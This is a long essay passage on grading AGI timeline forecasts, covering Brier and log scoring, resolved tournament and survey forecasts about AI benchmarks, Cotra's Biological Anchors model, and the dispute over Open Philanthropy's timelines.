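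There is a little evidence about longer forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some topics but not others, and it isn't obvious which kind AGI is. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance.

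Holding people accountable for how they judge past changes of AI timelines may not help much, because the subject is so uncertain and contentious. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability (2017)*, a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve people's judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

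When nothing better is available, a reviewer can reasonably use the findings about base rates and objections as hints about which forecasts to trust. But these findings are weak and come from different kinds of questions, so they should not outweigh a direct check of whether the evidence supported the update.

### Plausible paperwork

A critic could say that this procedure rewards whoever writes the most convincing document. A forecaster can pick a date on instinct and then add a base rate, a page of caveats and a table of assumptions.

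The tournaments partly support the critic. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. These changes improved the forecasts by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. The process group had become more persuasive, but its own forecasts were still less accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found that holding people accountable for their process added about 21 words to an explanation but improved accuracy less than half as much as training did. They also found that people's own reports of using base rates predicted accuracy only half as well as a software analysis of what they had written (.15 against .33), apparently because it was easier to report using base rates than to use them.

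The procedure partly protects against this because most of it doesn't depend on how well the forecaster writes. The reviewer compiles the list of evidence independently and estimates the Bayes factor from that list. If Hana had published forty pages about her programming result, she would still have needed a Bayes factor of 13.5. A forecaster who wrote two sentences and moved from 10% to 25% should get a better mark than she does. If a forecaster published only a number, the reviewer can still judge the size of the move but should record the reasoning as unknown, since people sometimes reason well and write nothing down.

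This checklist is also more reliable for old forecasts than for future ones. Forecasters who explained a change of timeline in 2020 were not writing for a reviewer with this checklist, so if they cited a base rate, they are more likely to have actually used it. Once forecasters know what reviewers look for, they will include it, and its presence will be weaker evidence of how they reached their forecasts.

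The hybrid group's results suggest a further safeguard. Its members had to answer for both their reasoning and their accuracy. They were nearly as accurate as the people who answered only for accuracy, and their explanations persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's. Many people with AI timelines have also made short-range predictions about benchmarks, revenue or particular abilities, and some of those have now resolved. A reviewer should check these predictions alongside the reasoning, because their outcomes don't depend on how well the person writes.

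## How to score the forecasts that have already resolved

Until AGI arrives, short-range forecasts that have already resolved are the best check on a forecaster, partly because older AGI forecasts are a poor alternative. Most were informal and had loosely defined targets. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. A short-term question has fixed wording and a deadline, and one person can answer dozens of them in a year. Researchers who study catastrophes face the same difficulty, and *Improving judgments of existential risk* similarly proposes having people forecast short-run, verifiable events that might lead to a catastrophe.

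### Two scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is

Brier score = 2(p − o)²

The 2 is there because the score adds the squared gap for "yes" to the equal squared gap for "no". Some people leave it out, which halves every score. With the 2, scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

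The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = log₂ p if the event happens, and log₂(1 − p) if it doesn't

A higher log score is better. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores −1. The difference between two people's log scores is one person's lead over the other in bits, the same measure used to compare Emma and Felix.

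Both rules are proper, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p, their expected Brier score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). The choice of p doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 30% has an expected score of 0.42 if they report 30%, and a worse one of 0.60 if they report 0%.

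A cruder measure is the plain distance between the forecast and the result. Under it, the same forecaster, who believes the chance is 30%, can expect a gap of 0.42 by saying 30% but only 0.30 by saying 0%, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Reviewers who informally judge who was "closest" use something like this measure.

### The Olympiad gold medal

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. One of the 172 questions was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

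| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given that AI reached gold | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Log score, given that AI reached gold | −5.44 | −3.54 |
| Brier score if it had not | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Log score if it had not | −0.03 | −0.13 |

The experts assigned 3.7 times as much probability to AI winning gold as the superforecasters did, so they scored 1.9 bits better. Both groups still scored worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50%. If AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have scored a tenth of a bit better than the experts.

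The two rules score very low probabilities differently. A forecaster who had said 0.1% would have a Brier score of 2.00, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 1.91, but a log score of −9.97, 4.5 bits worse than theirs. The log score is therefore better at separating forecasters in disputes about AI, which are often about events that one side thinks nearly impossible. Its drawback is that a single careless forecast of 0% can make the score minus infinity.

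The Institute's figure of 2.3% lies between the 1% that Yudkowsky recalled superforecasters giving and the 5% or more that a commenter found. If the superforecasters' probability was 2.3%, Yudkowsky's 16% would score about 2.8 bits better than theirs.

Models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for a gold medal. According to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one of the five had been harder, the models might have missed gold. The superforecasters would then have scored slightly better than the experts, even though neither group's reasoning would have changed.

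In February 2022, Paul Christiano wrote down beforehand how the result of a bet would change his mind, which few forecasters do. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he expected that a gold medal for AI would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, a Bayes factor of 2. He also calculated that he would gain only an eighth of a bit if AI missed gold, while Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won it.

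A commenter argued that one medal should not lead observers to double the weight they give to Yudkowsky, and suggested increasing it by about 5%. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while the interesting question is whose picture of AI is right. Christiano largely agreed, and said it would be reasonable not to change one's view much either way.

### The record up to 2023

The complaint that forecasters underestimate AI is fairly recent. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

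Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on Metaculus in 2019 and reviewed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of new papers. The reviewer doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI. One concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Someone could have picked questions from this set to make forecasters look either too excited about AI or not excited enough.

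The crowd did not do especially well. Its average log score on questions with a numerical answer was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. A guess spread evenly across the whole range would score zero.

Two surveys of AI researchers got surprisingly different scores, although they used the same wording and the same kind of respondent. Scott Alexander graded both in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By 2023, they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome had fallen outside their 90% range. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones came sooner than the researchers expected and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. These researchers predicted that AI would become good enough to win the World Series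 of Poker in 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019.

Alexander suspects that many respondents in both years gave a number of years that sounded right, such as six for a problem of medium difficulty. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. That is about halfway between no change, as expected if people were predicting a fixed date, and six years, as expected if they were repeating "in six years". If he is right, the 2016 group was accurate partly because AI happened to advance in about the time that sounded right to them. A reviewer in 2022 who had graded only the first survey would have recommended trusting the second.

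### Forecasts about 2025 and 2026

The fullest record for 2025 comes from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
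| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

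Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, which is good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did.

Epoch's reviewer thinks forecasters as a group should hardly update after overestimating progress on SWE-bench, because their reasons for expecting rapid progress still look correct and the gap might be due to chance. Individuals whose forecasts were far off have more to learn. The reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores well above 50% and had thought 75% reasonable, and attributes these high expectations partly to overreacting to o3, an OpenAI model announced with a score of about 25% when the previous best was 2%. Other people seem to have overreacted slightly too. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10%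 above it afterwards.

The revenue forecasts were wrong for two reasons. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Correcting the starting figure would not have fixed their forecasts, because tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. A fair reviewer would blame the survey for the outdated figure and ask whether anybody could have foreseen such fast growth.

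Todd made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute had launched that June. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and Todd calls his answers rushed. His October 2026 review compares his forecasts with those of other groups.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
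|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
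| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on the two benchmarks but still greatly underestimated progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

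That ranking is plausible, but Todd is one of the forecasters being ranked, and he mostly compares central estimates with results, without calculating a proper score. The ranking also covers 18 months in which AI progress sped up, which would make almost anyone who habitually expects rapid progress look good. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

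Mathematics was the biggest surprise. The median forecast among researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. AI has since solved such problems, and Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026. In September it also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to produce new insights.

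We can't score the 2054 median without knowing what probability the researchers gave to the result happening by 2026. The penalty would be 4.3 bits if they gave it 5% and 6.6 bits if they gave it 1%. Todd's 7% by December 2027 gets a penalty of 3.8 bits. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys that Alexander graded, researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal moved in the right direction, from 2066 to 2037, but was still about a decade too late.

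### Many benchmarks, one cause

The 2022 tournament had four questions about AI performance that have resolved, and the experts beat the superforecasters on every one.

| Question | Superforecasters' probability for the result | Experts' probability | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
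| IMO gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

If these questions were independent, the leads would add up to 6.0 bits, or about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But language models improved faster than most people expected, and that probably drove all four results. If so, the experts were right about one thing, and a fair lead is closer to the average of 1.5 bits, or less than 3 to 1.

If every pair among n measurements has a correlation of r, the measurements carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four benchmarks count as 1.6 independent ones, 20 count as 1.9, and no number of benchmarks counts as more than two.

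Forecasters' errors on different benchmarks are probably highly correlated, though nobody knows the true correlation. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with scores on the coding and research benchmarks, perhaps because they all depend on the same underlying capability. Todd's two clear misses, on mathematics and programming, may therefore reflect a single error. The way a reviewer groups predictions can also change the verdict. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress at about 60% of the scenario's pace when averaging by category, but at 75% or more when averaging the individual predictions.

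Questions whose outcomes have different causes are more valuable than extra benchmarks. The same tournament included several questions about clean technology, on which the experts' optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The hydrogen and AI experts were different people, but both may have tended to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes forecasts more accurate when the field speeds up.

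### Famous misses and quiet hits

Several websites keep public lists of AI predictions and mark them right or wrong. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and judged that only one had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

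The 20% success rate mainly reflects whom the editors chose, so it doesn't show how often people who make predictions about AI are right in general. The editors collect what they call the loudest predictions, and people attract attention by predicting that something dramatic will happen soon. AI Prophecy Index (2025), another such site, follows different people, including Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, with 22 predictions each, and Ajeya Cotra, with 12. A success rate from that list would also mainly reflect its editors' choices.

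People rarely collect forecasts that correctly predicted little or no change. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, but this gets much less attention than their errors about mathematics.

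Judging forecasters only on the events that happened can greatly affect their reputations. Suppose a sceptic gives 5% to each of 20 dramatic events, an enthusiast gives each of them 20%, and one of the events happens. The sceptic scores 2 bits worse than the enthusiast on that event, and people will quote the forecast for years. Over all 20 events, the sceptic's total log score is −5.7 bits and the enthusiast's is −8.4, which puts the sceptic 2.7 bits ahead. The sceptic was also perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the events happened.

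Questions about when something will happen create a less obvious selection effect, because they resolve when it happens. Those that have resolved by 2026 are therefore disproportionately ones where AI progressed quickly. The questions about the IMO medal and famous open problems are both of this kind. If AI had managed neither by now, a forecast of 2054 would still be unresolved, and nobody would list it as a success.

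A reviewer can correct for this by choosing a cut-off date and asking what probability the forecaster gave to each event happening by then, including events that have not happened. Alexander's review of the 2016 survey comes close, because he counted milestones that were overdue in 2023, such as folding laundry and beating the best human players of Angry Birds. A reviewer is also safer taking every question from one tournament, or every prediction a person made in a given year, and settling on the list before looking at the results.

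### Claims graded to taste

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

The headcount is a fair test of Hinton's advice, since a hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff. But his forecast was about performance, and radiologists could remain in demand even if software read scans better than they did. To grade the forecast, the editors would have needed studies from about 2021 that compared software with radiologists, and the forecast might have failed that test too. Two AI models checked the verdict and agreed with it, but that doesn't make headcount the right measure of the forecast.

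The ledger's only hit is Yudkowsky's forecast on whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025, which he gave a probability of at least 16%. A 16% forecast means the event probably won't happen, and its log score when the event does happen is −2.6, which is worse than a 50% forecast would get. Yudkowsky deserves credit for beating Christiano and the superforecasters, but "hit" is the wrong word for his forecast. It would have been just as wrong to call it a miss if AI had fallen one problem short.

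Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also discards how late they came true. By Todd's rule of thumb, what a company leader predicts within six months happens within 18 months, and grading against the original deadline counts most of those predictions as simply wrong.

Careful wording reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. The 2025 survey asked four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its own models. Three resolved "yes", with median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. Together, these forecasts scored very slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on each question would have. The fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI revised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. Starting figures can also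 come from a different source. For o3 on FrontierMath, OpenAI had reported about 25%, while Epoch AI's own tests gave 18.7%.

A reviewer should write down what would count as success, based only on the forecaster's original words, and ideally have someone else do the grading. If two reasonable readings of those words lead to opposite verdicts, the claim was too vague to score.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

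Even a well-scored forecast about benchmarks may reveal little about when AGI will come, since someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to be decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for whom a large part of the disagreement about AGI is over how much benchmarks measure progress towards it.

The accuracy scores from the 2025 survey do not show whether shorter or longer AGI timelines were better. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but their average accuracy score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for people who expected such machines later. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39).

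Similarly, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers and superforecasters each lack the other's expertise, and that nobody has evidence about whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

A further difficulty is that forecasts may be less accurate the further ahead the event is. Tetlock's early studies of political experts found this pattern, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), but had no direct data on forecasts beyond about five years. Similarly, AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question.

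Long-range answers can also be unstable in a way that good short-range scores would not reveal. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median was 20.5% by 2050. In a survey soon afterwards, which defined AGI by its ability to replace human labour, superforecasters gave it only 13% by 2070. The definitions differ, and more superforecasters answered the later survey, but 20 extra years should have raised the number considerably. It is hard to say which of the two answers a superforecaster's good record supports.

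A forecaster's short-term record is most useful for checking the steps of their argument. If their early AGI date depends on coding ability doubling every few months, coding benchmarks test that step, and repeatedly slower progress should count heavily against the date. The benchmarks do not test the further claim that excellent coding leads to AGI. For a sceptic who expects fast progress on benchmarks but late AGI, the relevant record is their predictions about revenue, adoption or the automation of research.

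The Bostrom question will provide a slightly more direct test. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts, only five of whom answered, gave 9%. If he does, the experts will score 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score about 0.1 bits better.

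## The 2020 forecast that put the median around 2050

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report is unusually easy to review because she published the model, her reasons for the inputs and many of her doubts. When she posted it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She asked readers not to share its main charts on social media because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The number most people remember from it is the median of 2050, which critics now cite as a mistake.

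### How the model works

Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

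Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains the calculation. The hardest input to estimate is how many operations the training would need with 2020 methods. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it would take to produce something similar. She considered six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Typical number of operations | Weight |
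|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
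| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that answers short questions can learn from each one, but a model that runs a company might not get a result for months.

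Next, Cotra estimated how fast the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. She assumed it would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also capped the total reduction at about 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor, 1,000-fold for the medium and 10,000-fold for the long.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a million-fold. She expected spending on a single training run to rise quickly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted estimates that a developer could afford by then.

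### Affordable, arrived and transformative

| By the year | Chance that the training is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% |
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2036 | 17% |
| 2050 | 47% |
| 2053 | 50% |
| 2100 | 78% |

The most likely years were 2038 to 2045, with a little over 2% each. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra distinguished these probabilities from the chances that transformative AI will exist. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy quotes her explanation in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She expected the model to be too optimistic for a year like 2025, because developers might have the computation but lack suitable data, testing or regulatory approval, and too pessimistic for a year like 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then. She treated the result as a rough central estimate, and in *Two-year update on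 my personal AI timelines* (2022) she recalled that her overall view in 2020 had been close to it.

Transformative AI is also a more demanding milestone than AGI, which affects how far she seems to have moved since. In 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040, and by 2025 she gave a median of 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model had put the chance by then at about 10%. The two forecasts don't show a fivefold rise in probability, because the newer one was for a considerably weaker milestone and the 10% was the chance that training transformative AI would be affordable.

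### What went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) credits Cotra with correctly expecting AI to improve mainly through more computation, and with coming close on both spending and the price of computation. Her large error was in estimating how fast algorithms improve.

His figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox on a later version of the model. Tom Davidson published that version in 2023, adding the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Cotra and Davidson expected "effective computation", the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. They were closer on the number of operations, which they expected to grow about 2.8-fold a year. It grew 3.6-fold, partly because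 training runs became longer, which neither had allowed for.

Alexander puts the distance to AGI at roughly 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At constant rates, the journey takes this long:

| Assumption | Algorithms, per year | Effective computation, per year | Years to gain a factor of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| The same, with the measured rate for algorithms | 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
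| All measured rates | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

The error about algorithms accounts for about eight and a half of the ten years between the top and bottom rows. This fits Alexander's remark that correcting one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current forecasts.

But the table leaves out Cotra's limits on the total saving. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for 13 years, the saving would be more than a million-fold, above the limit for every anchor. Under her own assumptions, the medium-horizon anchor would have reached its 1,000-fold limit by about 2040. At a faster rate, it would have reached the same limit by about 2026, which would have made no difference after 2040. Anyone correcting the forecast would therefore have had to raise the limits as well as the rate.

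This may explain a claim from the earlier debate about algorithmic progress. In a 2022 review of the report, excerpted in the wiki entry *Moore's Law*, Alexander gave Open Philanthropy's side: "The model isn't very sensitive to changes in that term." Four years later, he attributed most of the error to that term.

When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a set of forecasts. The growth rates have been observed, but the claim that Cotra's median was about 20 years too late still depends on AGI arriving around 2030. Cotra also gave a small probability to transformative AI arriving before 2027, so its absence so far is little evidence for or against her forecast.

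### What Cotra could have known

Cotra lists her evidence on algorithms in a passage that Alexander reprints. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, which is a halving about every 16 months. Software for a standard set of mathematical planning problems had improved slightly faster, halving its running time about every 13 months. Cotra did not study a 2013 survey of six fields in detail but relied on Paul Christiano's summary of it, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

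Cotra then chose slower rates than her main source suggested. She argued that researchers had been able to work directly on narrow, well-defined problems like image recognition, but could not yet test improvements on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

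The adjustment was defensible, and it accounts for less than four of the ten years of error. A halving every 16 months means algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. At that rate instead of 1.3, the progress in the table would take 18 years. The measured 3.0-fold improvement means a halving every seven and a half months, much faster than any figure she cited.

She could still have looked further. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this than on any of the other three main components. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) similarly says that most of her effort went into the computation requirement, an estimate that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

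The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this too. His main argument was that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. Almost as an aside, he quoted Cotra's admission about algorithms and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander rejects the main argument but thinks the aside identified the source of the error.

A reviewer should give nostalgebraist only some credit for this, because he questioned how far anyone should trust the estimate but did not predict that algorithms would improve faster. The report also attracted many criticisms, and a reviewer who searches them for remarks about algorithms does so already knowing which input failed.

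Cotra's focus on horizon length is also less clearly a mistake than it now seems. She named it as her largest uncertainty. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which amounts to nine years at the growth rate she expected, about the same as the error over algorithms. She therefore had good reason to study horizons closely, but not to spend so little time on the rate of algorithmic progress, which compounds every year.

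Another weakness was that Cotra gave the computation requirement an enormous range but used a single fixed rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later called the model overconfident for this reason, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. His criticism of the fixed values could have been made in 2020. But he had two more years of data when he guessed the rate, so his guess is weak evidence of what Cotra should have expected.

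Suppose Cotra had allowed a 25% chance that algorithms would improve much faster than she expected, and a 60% chance that training would be affordable by 2036 if they did. With a 17% chance otherwise, her overall probability for 2036 would have been about 28%. Her median might have moved by only a few years, but readers would have seen a much larger chance of early arrival.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

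In December 2025 Yudkowsky argued on a forum that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it had reached bad timelines through bad reasoning and had let those timelines control funding. He blamed the organisation more than Cotra because it had chosen and sponsored the work. He said that his 2021 critique looked clearly correct in retrospect, and that it had explained why the analysis was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Only the second claim bears on the quality of the reasoning.

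He asked people who had been there for evidence against his view. He wanted to know whether people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, or whether the organisation had promoted such views in public. Evidence that staff had merely discussed shorter timelines was not enough.

One reply was that long timelines had been a reasonable prior, a starting belief held before the strongest evidence arrived. Even senior researchers at OpenAI had been unsure that their methods would scale. This is a fair defence of someone who had not studied the question, but a weaker one for an organisation that had sponsored a report of more than 150 pages, because the report's own reasoning has to justify its forecast.

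Others said that funding decisions had taken short timelines into account. According to one participant, many staff had medians under 30 years, and many believed their money would do more good if AI came early and was dangerous. The participant had the impression that most of the AI safety funding went to work aimed at such cases. Another recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the organisation, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared encouraging others to build AI. If these accounts are right, they support the organisation on funding but Yudkowsky on what it promoted in public.

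These recollections were offered years later in an argument about blame, as was Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him that Cotra's views were representative. Documents from the time are better evidence. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the method was the biggest input into his thinking on timelines apart from trust in other people, and put his own median around 2060. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also from 2021, he called the method the best available for a best guess, though less trustworthy than established methods like climate modelling. So Yudkowsky is right that a leader of the organisation relied on the method when forming his views.

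But in a reply below Karnofsky's post, a commenter who appears to be Karnofsky says he often acted as though there were only 10 to 15 years left, partly because he thought he could have more influence if that were true. A funder can rely on a forecast with a late median and still spend money on the chance that AI comes early. To find out how far Open Philanthropy did so, someone would have to check which of its grants from before late 2022 made sense only if AI arrived early, and which only if it arrived late.

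Davidson's work on faster timelines also began before ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release, though Open Philanthropy published it only afterwards.

Yudkowsky's charge against "Oxford" effective altruists seems weaker. In 2017, one participant had run an exercise with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, much earlier than Cotra's 2020 median of around 2050.

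Defenders also argued that others had missed by more. In 2022 superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. She predicted the growth in spending better than some skilled forecasters did, but that does not excuse her treatment of algorithms. Forecasts of very early dates could also still prove wrong, which would count in Cotra's favour.

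Yudkowsky did not accept that a stated 10% chance of AGI by 2036 excused the organisation. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who tells everyone that there is a 10% chance of trouble within a week. The comparison assumes that the people on deck could already see the water coming in, but whether the danger was visible in 2020 is the question under dispute.

### Yudkowsky's critique by the same standard

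*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a dialogue between its author and various opponents, most of them imaginary. Yudkowsky avoided naming a year, but wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". Forecasts have since moved strongly in that direction, but his reasons need to be judged separately from that shift.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that we can learn almost nothing from biology about when AGI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing the number of operations that brains and computers perform was no better, because AGI would use computation in a completely different way. Karnofsky replied that computation differs from power consumption, since AI performance had been improving steadily with more computation and was approaching insect-like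 abilities with roughly as much computation as an insect brain performs. The evidence available in 2020 supports Karnofsky, at least in treating computation as informative.

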